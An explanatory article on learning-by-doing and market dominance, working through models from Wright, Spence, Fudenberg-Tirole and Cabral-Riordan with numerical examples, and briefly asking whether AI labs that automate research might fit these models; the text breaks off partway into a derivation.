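# Learning curves and market dominance: when experience widens a leader's advantage, and whether AI labs fit the models

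## What is a learning curve, and what would it mean for a leader's advantage to grow?

A learning curve shows how a firm's cost of making one more unit of a product changes with the number of units it has already made. In many industries, from shipbuilding to semiconductors, the cost of a unit falls as output accumulates, which economists call learning-by-doing. This matters for competition because a firm gets its experience by selling. Whoever sells more today has lower costs tomorrow, lower costs allow a lower price, and a lower price brings in more sales. On that reasoning, a small early lead should grow until one firm has the whole market. But the firm that is behind can follow the same reasoning, and it may be willing to sell at a loss for a while to catch up. Economists have built models of this contest since the early 1980s, and their results differ.

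People now ask the same question about AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, because these labs use their own models to do part of the research behind the next ones. If better models speed up that research, a lab with a small lead in automating it might widen that lead, as a manufacturer far down its learning curve might. Its rivals might also catch up.

### Wright's curve

Accounts of the learning curve usually start with a 1936 paper by T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, Wright plotted the cost of an airplane against its place in the production sequence and got a falling curve that flattened out, which became a straight line on logarithmic scales. The data were thin, with fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in another. Thompson's *The Relationship between Unit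 Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (2012) notes that Wright was careful not to call the result a learning curve. It adds that the idea of an organization learning in this way had figured in military procurement for at least a decade by then.

A straight line on logarithmic scales is a power law:

c(e) = c(1) · e^(−b)

Here e is the firm's know-how, or stock of useful experience, with e = 1 when the firm makes its first unit. The cost of that unit is c(1), and b sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of e reduces cost to 2^(−b) times its previous level. This factor is the progress ratio, so b = −log2(progress ratio).

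The traditional figure for aircraft is 80 percent. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, explains that this means the eighth plane takes 80 percent as much labor as the fourth, and the hundredth takes 80 percent as much as the fiftieth. The same proportional saving requires building four more planes early on and fifty more later, which is why the curve flattens.

The formula above gives the cost of the latest airplane, but according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, Wright's 1936 hypothesis concerned the cumulative average labor cost, meaning the average over all airplanes built so far. If the average over N units is a · N^(−b), the total is a · N^(1−b), and one more unit adds roughly (1−b) · a · N^(−b). So the cost of the latest unit is below the average but falls at the same rate.

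Now take a progress ratio of 0.85, which makes b about 0.234, and let the first unit cost 10.

| Know-how (e) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit cost | 10.00 | 8.50 | 6.86 | 6.14 | 5.83 | 5.39 | 5.30 |

Moving from the first unit to the second lowers the cost by 1.50, while moving from the fourteenth to the fifteenth lowers it by less than 0.09. If the leader is at 5 on this curve and the laggard (the firm with less know-how) is at 1, the leader's cost per unit is about 3.1 lower. If they are at 14 and 10, the same four-unit lead makes it only about 0.4 lower.

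Some curves also have a floor, a point after which cost stops falling. If that point is the fifteenth unit, a leader that reaches it has nothing more to learn, and the laggard closes the remaining cost gap just by continuing to produce.

### Learning, scale and research

Learning-by-doing is easy to confuse with economies of scale. Learning depends on total output to date, while economies of scale depend on the rate of output, such as units per month. A plant that makes 10 units a month for ten years gains the same experience as one that makes 100 a month for one year, but the second operates at ten times the scale.

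The effects of experience and scale are distinct in theory but often hard to separate in data. Wright attributed the falling cost of airplanes to workers' growing proficiency, fewer disruptive changes, the spreading of set-up time over more airplanes, and the use of less skilled labor as tooling and standard procedures were introduced. Mishina observes that this list matches, almost point for point, Adam Smith's explanation of a pin factory's productivity, which was about the division of labor that large-scale production permits. When a factory is ramping up, its monthly output and cumulative output also rise together, so it is hard to separate their effects on cost with a regression.

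Mishina studied Boeing's wartime B-17 bomber plant in Seattle. The five planes delivered in September 1941 took 142,837 direct labor hours each. By August 1944, each plane took 15,316 hours. A simple learning-curve regression fits these data very well and gives a fall in labor hours of about 28 percent per doubling of cumulative output, but Mishina warns that the estimate is biased. Over the same period, monthly deliveries rose from 5 to a peak of 362. Then, as Boeing cut B-17 production, labor per plane rose to 21,357 hours in December 1944. A power law in cumulative output cannot produce this increase, because cumulative output was still rising. Lost scale, the disruption of converting the plant to another bomber, or some loss of know-how might explain it.

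The distinction also affects market structure. If a firm's unit cost at any given moment is the same however much it makes, learning makes the industry a natural monopoly, because one firm that does all the producing, and so all the learning, can supply the market more cheaply than several could. But Petrakis, Rasmusen and Roy (1996) show in *The Learning Curve in a Competitive Industry* that learning is compatible with a market of many small firms, none of which can influence the price, if unit cost rises steeply enough when a firm makes more in one period. In their model, stronger learning does not always lead to higher concentration.

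A firm can also lower its costs by paying for research. Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and market dominance*, cover both research and learning-by-doing in one general model, but distinguish them by timing. A firm that does research spends money on a better process before it competes, then goes to market with the lower cost. When a firm learns by doing, it invests through its sales, giving up some profit today by producing more than the profit-maximizing amount.

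Learning from experience has a strategic side that research lacks, because a rival that wins a customer also takes away the experience of serving that customer. The rival can make a research budget harder to afford, but it can't take the budget away as directly.

### Four ways for an advantage to grow

People who say that a leader's advantage is growing could mean its lead in experience, its cost advantage, its lower price or its market share. These do not necessarily move together.

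Suppose two firms sell to twenty buyers, one unit per buyer, and both follow the curve from the table. The leader charges the lower price throughout and wins nine of the first ten sales and six of the next ten.

| | After 10 sales | After 20 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold, leader and laggard | 9 and 1 | 15 and 5 |
| Lead in units | 8 | 10 |
| Cost of the next unit, leader and laggard | 5.83 and 8.50 | 5.22 and 6.57 |
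| Cost gap | 2.67 | 1.35 |
| Leader's share of the last ten sales | 90% | 60% |

The leader's advantage in experience has grown from 8 units to 10, but its cost advantage has halved and its share of sales has fallen by a third. It still has the lower price and is still more likely to win the next sale. An observer would therefore report a runaway leader if they counted only units, but a market returning to balance if they looked only at costs or shares.

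The laggard can also end up charging less than the leader, despite its higher cost, if it competes hard enough for sales. After ten sales in the example, one more sale would lower the laggard's cost by 0.77, from 8.50 to 7.73, and the leader's by 0.13. The laggard learns much more from a sale, so it has a reason to compete for one even at a price below its own current cost.

But the leader usually gains more from a given cut in unit cost, because it expects to sell more units and tends to earn a bigger margin on each. Athey and Schmutzler find that this gives the leader the stronger incentive to improve in many standard models of competition. They also identify two things that can work against this effect. Leaders may run out of things to learn, and firms that look far enough ahead may behave differently from firms that consider only the present. Much of the disagreement between models is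 about whether the leader's stronger incentive outweighs the forces that work against it.

### How the models set up the contest

Most of the models concern a duopoly, a market with two sellers. In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, Cabral and Riordan (1994) model buyers who arrive one after another and choose between two somewhat different products. The firms cannot predict each buyer's tastes exactly, so a lower price raises a firm's chance of making the sale without guaranteeing it. A laggard can therefore win a sale by chance, and a leader cannot exclude its rival just by charging slightly less.

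In the simplest models, the state of the industry is a pair of numbers giving each firm's know-how. At (5, 1), the first firm has know-how of 5 and the second has know-how of 1. If the second firm makes the next sale, the state becomes (5, 2).

Each firm values future profit, but less than present profit. Economists express this with a discount factor between 0 and 1. At a factor of 0.9, a profit of 100 next year counts as 90 today, and the same profit a year later counts as 81. A firm with a factor near 0 gives future profit almost no weight, so it has little reason to take a loss now to gain experience. A patient firm, with a factor near 1, may accept a large loss if the experience brings enough profit later.

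To predict prices, the modeler must specify what each firm expects the other to do. The standard assumption is a Markov perfect equilibrium. Each firm's strategy is a rule that gives its price in every possible state. The two strategies form an equilibrium if neither firm could do better by changing its strategy while the other keeps its own. This must hold from every state, even those the industry is unlikely to reach. "Markov" means that the rules depend only on the current state, so at (5, 1) the firms charge the same prices whether the leader got there through five years of steady sales or one lucky month. This rules out grudges, as well as deals in which each firm keeps its price high as long as the other did so last year. If the laggard prices aggressively in such an equilibrium, it does so because that is its best choice from the current state.

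### Increasing dominance and action-reaction

We can now check the snowball argument by asking whether two properties hold. Increasing dominance means that the leader charges the lower price and so is more likely to win the next sale. Cabral and Riordan also define a stricter property, under which a firm's chance of winning rises with the length of its lead. They call it "increasing increasing dominance", but we will call it strong increasing dominance. If a leader has a 60 percent chance of the next sale whether it is one unit ahead or ten, there is increasing dominance but not the strong kind. If the chance rises from 60 to 70 to 80 percent as the lead lengthens, both properties hold. Whether a market has either property depends partly on how much the firms discount the future, and Cabral and Riordan construct examples in which both fail.

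The terminology varies. Athey and Schmutzler call increasing dominance "weak" when the leader invests more than the laggard and "strong" when the leader's market share rises. The twenty-sale example shows how much these meanings can differ, since the leader was the favorite for every sale and its share still fell.

The opposite pattern is action-reaction, in which the laggard tries harder and the gap tends to close. The term appears in Vickers (1986), *The evolution of market structure when there is a sequence of innovations*, which examines whether one firm extends its technological lead or leadership keeps changing hands when firms face repeated opportunities to innovate. On a learning curve, the laggard would typically react by undercutting the leader's price to win the sale and move down the steep part of its curve. The leader would gain little from defending its position because its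 curve is nearly flat there.

Economists often measure how lopsided a market is with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. Two equal firms give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and a monopoly gives 1. In the twenty-sale example, the index falls from 0.82 for the first ten sales to 0.52 for the next ten. The index does not show which firm is ahead. If two firms alternate each year between 80 and 20 percent of sales, it stays at 0.68 even though neither firm keeps its lead for more than a year.

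## Why did the first models expect learning to concentrate a market?

In the first formal models of competition with learning curves, firms chose how much to produce, and the price settled at the level that would sell the total. Economists call this quantity competition, or Cournot competition. The usual starting point is Spence's *The Learning Curve and Competition* (1981).

Part of the argument applies even to a firm without rivals. *学習効果と動態的市場競争*, a Japanese paper on learning and competition by 李, summarizes Spence's rule for a monopolist that doesn't discount the future and knows what its demand and costs will be. In every period, the firm should produce until the revenue from one more unit equals what a unit will cost at the end of its planning horizon. A firm whose unit cost is 10 today and will be 6 at the end should set its output from the start as if the cost were already 6. An extra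 unit today moves every later unit one step down the learning curve, so it raises the firm's total cost only by the cost of one more unit at the end.

A newcomer then faces a rival that prices as though it had already finished learning, while the newcomer's first units still cost 10. This makes learning a barrier to entry. Reshidi (2015), in *Learning and Spillovers under Imperfect Competition*, reports that Spence found the highest barriers at moderate rates of learning, not the fastest. Spence used numerical examples because the model's equations had no general solution.

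Suppose a firm's unit cost starts at 10 and falls by a fixed amount with each unit it makes until it reaches a floor of 5. An incumbent has made ten units when an entrant arrives, and each firm then makes ten more.

| Fall in cost per unit made | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant's extra cost on its first unit | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Entrant's extra cost over ten units | 10 | 27.5 | 5 |

The incumbent has little advantage to defend when learning is slow, and the entrant catches up after one unit when learning is very fast. That catch-up depends on the floor on unit cost. Under a pure power law, which has no floor, a firm with half the leader's experience always has a unit cost 18 percent higher than the leader's if the progress ratio is 0.85, and 43 percent higher if it is 0.70, so steeper learning always increases the firm's proportional cost disadvantage.

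### The two-period model

Fudenberg and Tirole (1983), in *Learning-by-Doing and Market Performance*, analyzed a two-period version with linear demand and linear learning, simple enough to solve by hand. Cabral and Riordan (1997), in *The Learning Curve, Predation, Antitrust, and Welfare*, build on this version and write it as follows.

Two firms sell the same product over two periods. The price is P = a − Q, where Q is their combined output. In the first period, each unit costs b to make. In the second, firm i's unit cost is b − γq_i, where q_i is its first-period output and γ is how much each of those units lowers the later unit cost. Neither firm learns from the other's output.

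The way to solve this is backwards. In the second period there is nothing left to learn for, so the firms play an ordinary quantity game. A firm with cost c_i facing a rival with cost c_j produces (a − 2c_i + c_j)/3, and its profit is the square of its output. Putting in the second-period costs gives:

second-period profit of firm i = ((a − b + 2γq_i − γq_j)/3)²

Take a = 20, b = 10 and γ = 0.3, and compare an equal split of eight first-period units with an unequal one.

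| First-period outputs | Second-period unit costs | Second-period outputs | Second-period profits | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 8.8 and 8.8 | 3.73 and 3.73 | 13.9 and 13.9 | 27.9 |
| 5 and 3 | 8.5 and 9.1 | 4.03 and 3.43 | 16.3 and 11.8 | 28.1 |

A firm that sells 5 units in the first period instead of 4 gains 2.33, and its rival, which sells 3 instead of 4, loses 2.15. Together the two firms earn 0.18 more when one is ahead. The difference arises after the first period, because their combined first-period profit is 16 either way (eight units sold at a price of 12 and a cost of 10).

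This happens because each extra unit a firm makes in the first period adds more to its second-period profit than the unit before. (Second-period profit is convex in the firm's own first-period output, with a second derivative of 8γ²/9, which is positive for any γ above zero.) If the rival makes 4 units, a firm's fourth unit adds 1.45 to its second-period profit and its fifth adds 1.53. A firm with a lower unit cost chooses to sell more, so it gains more from the next cut in cost. This is the stronger incentive that Athey and Schmutzler found for leaders.

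### Producing more so that the rival produces less

A firm in this model has two reasons to expand early. Making one more unit today lowers the cost of each later unit by γ. It also leads the rival to produce less later, because the rival will face a competitor with lower costs, and the rival's lower output raises the price. In the linear model, the second effect is worth a third as much as the first.

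With a discount factor of 0.9, the example gives these equilibrium outputs for each firm:

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Learning, with the rival's later output taken as fixed | 3.67 | 3.70 |
| Learning, with the rival's later response taken into account | 3.78 | 3.71 |

In the second row output rises over time, and in the third it falls. Likewise, Fudenberg and Tirole prove that output rises over time when firms ignore their effect on rivals, and that strategic incentives can reverse this. In the example, both firms expand by the same amount, so neither gets ahead, and each ends up about 2 percent poorer than if both had ignored the strategic effect. The result shows how hard firms will compete for early volume. Fudenberg and Tirole also suggest taxes and subsidies that would move some of the incentive to produce into the later, less competitive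 phase.

Early papers disagreed about how much this strategic effect matters. Spence found little difference between firms that commit to their outputs in advance and firms that respond to each other. Reshidi reports that Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer attributed this to Spence's choice of demand curve, and Fudenberg and Tirole's larger effect to linear demand and quantity competition. In their *Multimarket Oligopoly*, the sign of the effect depends on how the rival reacts. A rival that chooses quantities normally produces less when it faces a lower-cost competitor, which helps the firm that learned, whereas a rival that chooses prices normally cuts its price, which hurts that firm. Early aggression therefore has a strategic drawback under price competition, though the firm still saves directly from learning.

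### When equal firms can end up as a monopoly

The convexity in the example is too weak to make two equal firms diverge, because each extra unit sold in the first period lowers the price of all the others. According to Cabral and Riordan, this price effect outweighs the convexity when δγ² is below 3/4, where δ is the discount factor. The firms' reactions to each other's output then die away, and the equal split is the only equilibrium. In the example, δγ² is only 0.081.

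When γ rises to 1, δγ² rises to 0.9. The equal split is still an equilibrium, with each firm making about 5.4 units and selling them below cost, but there is also another kind, in which one firm makes ten units and the other makes none. The first firm sells its units at cost and lowers its unit cost from 10 to zero. In the second period it charges its monopoly price of 10 and earns 100. The other firm still has a unit cost of 10, so it can't profitably sell anything.

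The excluded firm could not do better by producing. Making q units in the first period would have lost it q² and added only 0.4q² to its discounted later profit. The two firms' combined profit has a present value of 90 in this outcome, compared with 39 if they share the market. So initially identical firms can end in monopoly if learning is strong enough and they care enough about the future, but the model doesn't determine which firm wins or whether they split the market equally instead.

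Bobtcheff, Crampes and Lefouili (2018) give a more general test for exclusion in *Demand Shocks, Learning-by-Doing and Exclusion*. The laggard survives the second period only if its unit cost is below the price the leader would charge as a monopolist. A large cost gap alone does not exclude it.

Bobtcheff and colleagues apply this to subsidies for solar power. Six of the ten largest solar panel makers were European in 2008, but by 2017 only one was, a German-Korean company. They suggest that subsidies open to all producers may have widened the efficiency gap between European and Asian manufacturers. In their linear model, though, extra early demand helps to exclude the laggard only if the laggard learns much more slowly than the leader, roughly half as fast or less with learning as mild as in the first example. The leader's monopoly price falls by only half of its cost saving, so a laggard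 that learns nearly as fast becomes harder to exclude.

### How a small head start accumulates

Exactly equal firms are a special case, and much of the pessimism about competition came from what happens when firms are unequal. In *Learning-by-Doing, Market Structure and Industrial and Trade Policies*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1988) identified conditions under which competition leads to monopoly and others under which competition persists. According to Reshidi, they emphasized that when firms are unequal, even a minimal difference at the start can end with one firm holding the whole market.

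For example, suppose that in the two-period model one firm's first-period cost is 9, the other's is 10, and the discount factor is still 0.9.

| γ | First-period outputs | Second-period cost gap | Leader's share of second-period sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 and 3.00 | 1.00 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 4.73 and 3.21 | 1.46 | 59% |
| 0.6 | 6.07 and 3.04 | 2.82 | 66% |
| 0.8 | 9.28 and 0.83 | 7.76 | 90% |

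The lower-cost firm produces more, learns more, and begins the second period further ahead. With mild learning, the head start grows by about half but barely changes market shares. At γ = 0.8, the same head start gives the leader nine tenths of the market, even though δγ² is still below 3/4.

Two features of the set-up help the leader. Learning is linear, so the ninth unit lowers cost by as much as the first, whereas on Wright's curve a sale would lower the laggard's cost far more than the leader's. The game also ends after the second period, so a laggard can't accept losses in that period in order to recover in a third. The table therefore shows that a head start can grow, but not that it would keep growing in an industry that lasts longer and has a flattening learning curve.

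The threat of new entry may not help much either. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1985), in an earlier version of the paper with the same title, consider an incumbent and a potential entrant that would have to pay a small, unrecoverable fixed cost to enter. In their central example, the potential entrant does not affect the incumbent's behavior. An entrant that expects to compete against a rival with lower costs may be unable to earn back even a small entry cost.

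### Learning with many small firms

All the duopoly examples so far assume that a firm's unit cost doesn't depend on how much it makes in a period. Under that assumption, learning creates a natural monopoly. A firm that takes the market price as given would want to grow without limit, because making more would lower the cost of its later units. Fudenberg and Tirole therefore found that learning is incompatible with perfect competition, in which no firm is large enough to influence the price.

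Petrakis and colleagues replace this with the textbook assumption that marginal cost rises with current output, as it would if a firm had to pay for overtime or crowd its plant. They add a fixed cost and free entry. Each firm still overproduces at first to gain experience, but at some point the cost of expanding faster outweighs the value of learning more, which leaves room for other firms.

In one of their numerical examples, the price falls from 8.76 in the first period to 6.78 in the second, and each firm's output rises from 2.39 to 3.11. Each firm loses 0.478 in the first period and earns 0.531 in the second, so it breaks even overall at a discount factor of 0.9. The second-period profit attracts no new firms, because a newcomer without experience would need a price of at least 8.94 to break even. Learning keeps new firms out, as it did in Spence's account, but the market already has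 many firms, and none can influence the price.

When demand in the example is stronger and less sensitive to price, about 4 percent of the firms leave after the first period, as they planned from the start. They produce less than the others in that period and break even, while the rest take a loss to gain experience. No firm in the model acts strategically, but to an outsider who saw large firms cut their prices, small ones disappear, and the survivors' profits rise, this would look a lot like an attempt to drive out competitors. Petrakis and colleagues prove that the outcome is socially efficient even though the departing firms' experience goes to waste. Having more firms at the beginning avoids the high cost of each one producing too much before it has learned.

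The effect of learning on concentration also depends on which cost it reduces. In another of their examples, learning that lowers the cost of each unit leaves the industry with about 6 percent fewer firms than it would have without learning. If equally strong learning lowers the fixed cost instead, the industry has about 11 percent more firms, because a smaller firm can then break even.

The earlier results still hold in a market with two firms and flat costs, so a laggard there has no such protection. But the cost of expanding quickly can vary by industry. Petrakis and colleagues point out that a 1982 study by Lieberman found no systematic relation between learning and industry concentration.

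## When does the cost leader charge the lower price?

In the two-period models, the laggard has no time to catch up and no flattening learning curve to help it. Cabral and Riordan's model has both the time and the flattening curve. There is no last period, and in each period two sellers set prices instead of quantities to compete for one buyer whose tastes they can't observe. Each sale moves the winner's unit cost one step down the learning curve, until it reaches its minimum after a fixed number of sales. The loser's cost doesn't change. Neither firm leaves the market, loses know-how, or learns from the other's sales.

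This game has exactly one Markov perfect equilibrium, and it is symmetric, meaning that if the two firms swapped positions, they would also swap prices. Because the equilibrium is unique, costs, tastes and the discount factor determine whether the leader dominates. If there were several equilibria, the leader might dominate only because everyone expects it to.

### How a firm sets its price

To get a formula for the price, we need to say how buyers' tastes vary. The usual choice in later versions of the model is logit demand, which makes a firm's chance of winning the sale

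D = 1 / (1 + e^((own price − rival's price)/σ))

The number σ measures how strongly buyers' tastes differ. With σ = 1, a firm that charges the same as its rival wins the sale half the time, and one that charges 1 less wins it 73 percent of the time. As σ shrinks toward zero, nearly every buyer goes to the cheaper firm.

Write W for the value of a firm's future profits if it wins the current sale, L for their value if the rival wins, and β for the discount factor. The firm then chooses its price to maximize

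D · (price − cost + β·W) + (1 − D) · β·L

which is the same as

β·L + D · (price − cost + β·(W − L))

The difference W − L is the prize. A firm that wins gets today's margin plus the discounted prize, so the discounted prize affects its price just as an equal reduction in cost would.

Now let the firm raise its price by a tiny amount. It gains that amount whenever it still makes the sale, which has probability D. But its chance of winning falls at the rate D(1 − D)/σ, and each lost sale costs it the margin and the discounted prize. At the best price the gain and the loss balance, which gives

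price = cost − β·prize + σ/(1 − D)

The last term is the markup. It is larger for a firm that is more likely to win, and equals 2σ when the firms are equally likely to win.

For a worked example, let the unit cost start at 6 and fall to a floor of 4 after a single sale, with σ = 1 and β = 0.9. Once both firms are at the floor, there is no prize left. Each charges 4 + 2 = 6, earns 1 per period on average, and has a value of 10. Before that comes a stretch in which one firm has reached the floor and the other has yet to make its first sale:

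| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Prize | 0.22 | 1.78 |
| Discounted prize | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| Markup | 2.22 | 1.82 |
| Price | 6.02 | 6.22 |
| Chance of winning the sale | 55% | 45% |

The leader is cheaper, but only just. A cost advantage of 2 has turned into a price advantage of 0.20.

### Building know-how and denying it

A firm can value a sale because of what it learns or because of what its rival fails to learn. Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2012), in *The economics of predation*, call these the advantage-building motive and the advantage-denying motive. If V is the firm's value with both firms' know-how as it stands today, the prize splits into the two:

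prize = (W − V) + (V − L)

The first bracket is what the firm gains by moving down its own learning curve, and the second is the loss it avoids by keeping its rival from moving down the rival's curve.

In the table above, each firm happens to have only one of the motives. The leader has nothing more to learn, so its whole prize of 0.22 comes from denying, which keeps the laggard's cost at 6 for another period. The laggard's prize of 1.78 comes entirely from building, because the leader's cost can't fall any further. At the start, when both firms have a cost of 6, the prize is 2.00, with 1.82 from building and 0.18 from denying.

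The split matters mostly for antitrust law, since a low price looks more like predation when denial is the main reason for it. Which firm charges less depends only on the total.

### Cost gap, prize gap, markup gap

Subtracting one firm's pricing rule from the other's gives

laggard's price − leader's price = cost gap − β·(prize gap) − markup gap

The cost gap and the prize gap are each the laggard's value minus the leader's, while the markup gap is the leader's markup minus the laggard's. *Dynamic Seller Competition When Buyers Have Bargaining Power* (Deng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) still uses this decomposition, where the three parts are production costs, dynamic incentives and static markups, in a model that generalizes Cabral and Riordan's.

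The markup gap can shrink the leader's price advantage but can't reverse it. With logit demand, the firm with the lower price is more likely to win and has the larger markup. If the markup gap made the leader's price higher than its rival's, the leader would have the smaller markup, and a smaller markup couldn't have erased its price advantage. So the leader charges the lower price exactly when the cost gap is bigger than the discounted prize gap.

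Only the prizes remain to be compared, and the leader's isn't necessarily larger. In the example, its prize is much smaller, and the leader charges the lower price only because its cost advantage exceeds that shortfall.

### Very impatient and very patient firms

Cabral and Riordan's main theorem is that strong increasing dominance holds if the discount factor is either low enough or high enough. Strong increasing dominance implies ordinary increasing dominance, because two level firms each have a 50 percent chance of making the next sale. If a firm's chance rises as its lead grows, any leader is more likely than its rival to make that sale.

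Firms that give the future almost no weight ignore the prize, so the firm with the lower cost charges the lower price, as it would in a market without learning. A longer lead over the same rival widens the cost gap and so improves the leader's chance of winning.

The high end is more surprising. Here is the unequal stretch of the example again, solved at four discount factors:

| Discount factor (β) | Cost gap | Discounted prize gap | Markup gap | Leader's price advantage | Leader's chance |
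|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0.000 | 1.363 | 0.637 | 65.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.029 | 1.342 | 0.629 | 65.2% |
| 0.9 | 2.000 | 1.409 | 0.395 | 0.196 | 54.9% |
| 0.99 | 2.000 | 1.940 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 50.5% |

As the firms become more patient, the laggard's larger prize cancels more and more of its cost disadvantage. It never cancels all of it.

The laggard will eventually have to make one unit at a cost of 6 instead of 4. Making that unit today costs it 2 extra but saves it from paying the same 2 later. A firm that didn't care about delay would therefore treat today's unit as costing 4, the same as the leader's, and both firms would price as if they had already reached the cost floor.

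A firm that discounts the future slightly prefers to pay later, because waiting one period saves it about (1 − β) times the bill. The saving is 0.20 at β = 0.9 and 0.02 at β = 0.99. These amounts nearly equal the leader's price advantages in the table. With a longer learning curve, the price advantage of a leader at the floor is roughly (1 − β) times the total extra costs the laggard still has to bear. A laggard that is further behind has more of these costs left, so the leader's price advantage grows with its lead, which gives strong increasing dominance.

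But this is a weak kind of dominance. The theorem shows only which firm charges less, and the price gap disappears as β approaches 1. At β = 0.99 the theorem still holds, but the leader wins 50.5 percent of the time, which an observer of a real market could not distinguish from even odds.

It is also hard to tell which firms count as patient, because the discount factor applies per sale, not per year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, β is about 0.91 for a firm that competes for one order a year and about 0.998 for one that competes for an order every week. But the weekly seller isn't necessarily closer to the limit, because its floor may be thousands of sales away. If its outstanding bill is large enough, even a tiny rate of interest on it is a serious handicap. A firm counts as patient only if the interest on the whole bill is small compared with how much buyers' tastes differ.

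### In between

The theorem does not cover intermediate discount factors. For the case in which a firm reaches its cost floor after two sales, Cabral and Riordan find further conditions that guarantee increasing dominance or its strong form. They also give examples of this case in which both properties fail.

The strong form fails even in a simple example. Suppose a firm learns very little from its first sale and a great deal from its second, so that its unit cost falls from 10.2 to 10 and then to a floor of 2. Demand is still logit with σ = 1. The leader is at the floor, and its rival is either two sales or one sale away from it.

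| Discount factor (β) | Leader's chance, rival two sales from the floor | Leader's chance, rival one sale from the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6% | 86.3% |
| 0.5 | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| 0.9 | 94.7% | 75.1% |
| 0.99 | 54.3% | 52.1% |

In three of the rows, the longer lead gives the better chance. At β = 0.5 it gives the worse one.

The leader's prize for winning the current sale is 8.0 when its rival is one sale from the floor, because the leader is about to lose a very profitable position. When the rival is two sales away, the danger is less immediate and the prize is only 2.6, so the leader cuts its price less. The rival is actually a little better off losing that earlier sale, since winning it would save almost nothing in costs and would provoke the leader into cutting its price more. At β = 0.9 the leader looks further ahead and competes hardest earlier, with a prize of 16.8 when the rival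 is two sales away and 2.0 when it is one sale away.

The leader is still more likely to make the next sale in every cell of the table. When learning ends after two sales and demand is logit, the model gives increasing dominance at every discount factor and for any costs that fall to a floor, not just for the values in the table. Cabral and Riordan's examples, in which even ordinary increasing dominance fails, presumably rely on tastes that vary in some other way. Under any distribution of tastes, increasing dominance can fail only if the laggard's discounted prize exceeds the leader's by more than the whole cost gap.

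The snowball argument holds up better in this model than one might expect, at least as a claim about who charges less. The stricter claim, that a longer lead always makes the leader more likely to win the next sale, can fail when most of the learning comes late on the curve.

### Why learning can make both firms poorer

Cabral and Riordan prove that if strong increasing dominance holds, both firms would be better off without learning, even though learning lowers their costs and is good for society as a whole.

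The first example had costs of 6 and then 4 and a discount factor of 0.9. Without learning, both firms would have a cost of 6 forever. They would charge 8, earn 1 each per period on average, and be worth 10 each. They would be worth the same with a permanent cost of 4 or 40, because every buyer buys one unit from one of the firms and the firms pass the whole cost on.

With learning, each firm is worth only 8.40 at the start. The sum of the changes, in present value, is as follows:

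| | Change due to learning |
|---|---|
| Two firms' profits | −3.2 |
| Buyers | +19.6 |
| Total | +16.4 |

The firms lose because they give up the gains from the advantage when they compete for it. Each knows that whoever makes the first sale will be the favorite for a while, so both cut their opening price to 6.20, barely above their cost of 6. The winner later earns back the profit it gave up, but the loser spends some time at a disadvantage.

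The pricing rule makes this exact. Putting the best price back into the firm's value gives

value = β·L + σ·D/(1 − D)

For two level firms, the last term is just σ, as it would be without learning, but L, the value of having lost, is different. Losing a sale would leave a firm no worse placed for the next one if there were no learning. With learning, the loser faces a stronger rival and, as long as leaders are favorites, has below-even odds until it catches up. This lowers L, and so lowers the firm's value at the start. The winner's gain doesn't appear in the formula because competition for the first sale has passed it on to the buyer.

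A firm that alone refused to compete for experience would not benefit, because it would lose sales more often. Both firms would gain from agreeing to ignore the learning curve when setting prices, but they would not do so in equilibrium, and antitrust authorities would prohibit such an agreement.

An earlier version of the paper, Cabral and Riordan's *Learning to Compete and Vice Versa* (1991), states without this condition that learning lowers industry profits. Cabral lists it in *Recent research* as the working paper that became the 1994 article. The 1991 version also finds that firms learn too slowly from society's point of view. In this market, one unit sells every period whatever the prices, so the speed of learning can only depend on which firm makes the sale.

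The leader's larger markup is probably part of the explanation. In the unequal stretch of the example, a planner who weighed production costs, buyers' tastes and later savings would send about 60 percent of buyers to the leader, but the leader's markup holds its share to 55 percent. Because that leader has finished learning, the markup slows only the saving in costs. On a longer learning curve, the same markup would keep the most experienced firm from learning as fast as it should. Deng and colleagues write, more cautiously, that learning may be too slow when sellers set prices.

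### A lead that runs out

Increasing dominance can't be permanent in this model. However far ahead the leader is, the laggard still makes occasional sales, and each one moves its cost toward the floor. The leader may reach the floor sooner because it charges less, but once both firms reach it, they charge the same price and split the market evenly.

The laggard can take a while to close the gap. In the first example, it does so after about two buyers on average. In the example with most of the learning in the second sale, a laggard with no sales, facing a leader at the floor, catches up after about 23 buyers at β = 0.9. A profit that far off is worth less than a tenth of its face value today. In that market, the firm that makes the first sale is worth 20.3 immediately afterwards and its rival 0.56, although each will eventually sell to half the buyers.

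The firms compete fiercely for the first sale to gain that lead. Each offers to pay the first buyer 5.59 to take a product that costs 10.2 to make. Before the sale, each firm is worth only 1.5, compared with 10 in a market without learning. Even a temporary lead can therefore account for nearly all the money at stake.

Very patient firms don't fight like this, because neither expects the lead to matter much. In the first example at β = 0.99, the opening price is 6.02, against 6 once both firms have reached the floor. Costs fall by a third, but the price hardly moves, so the learning curve would not be apparent from price data. Neither firm dominates, as each has about half the market.

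The even split at the end depends on the laggard staying in the market and both firms keeping what they have learned. Over those 23 buyers, a laggard with costs to cover and almost no sales might well leave. If it stays, it might sell too rarely to remember how to make the product cheaply.

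## When does the laggard cut prices harder and restore balance?

The larger the laggard's prize, the more of its cost disadvantage it can offset. One line of algebra covers both earlier examples, which differ in whose prize was larger. With costs of 6 and 4, the laggard's prize was about eight times the leader's. When nearly all the learning came with the second sale, the leader's prize was far larger while the laggard was two sales from the cost floor.

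### The prize identity

Let A be the leader's future value and B the laggard's. A plus sign marks their values if the leader wins the current sale, and a minus sign marks their values if the laggard wins it. Then

leader's prize = A⁺ − A⁻

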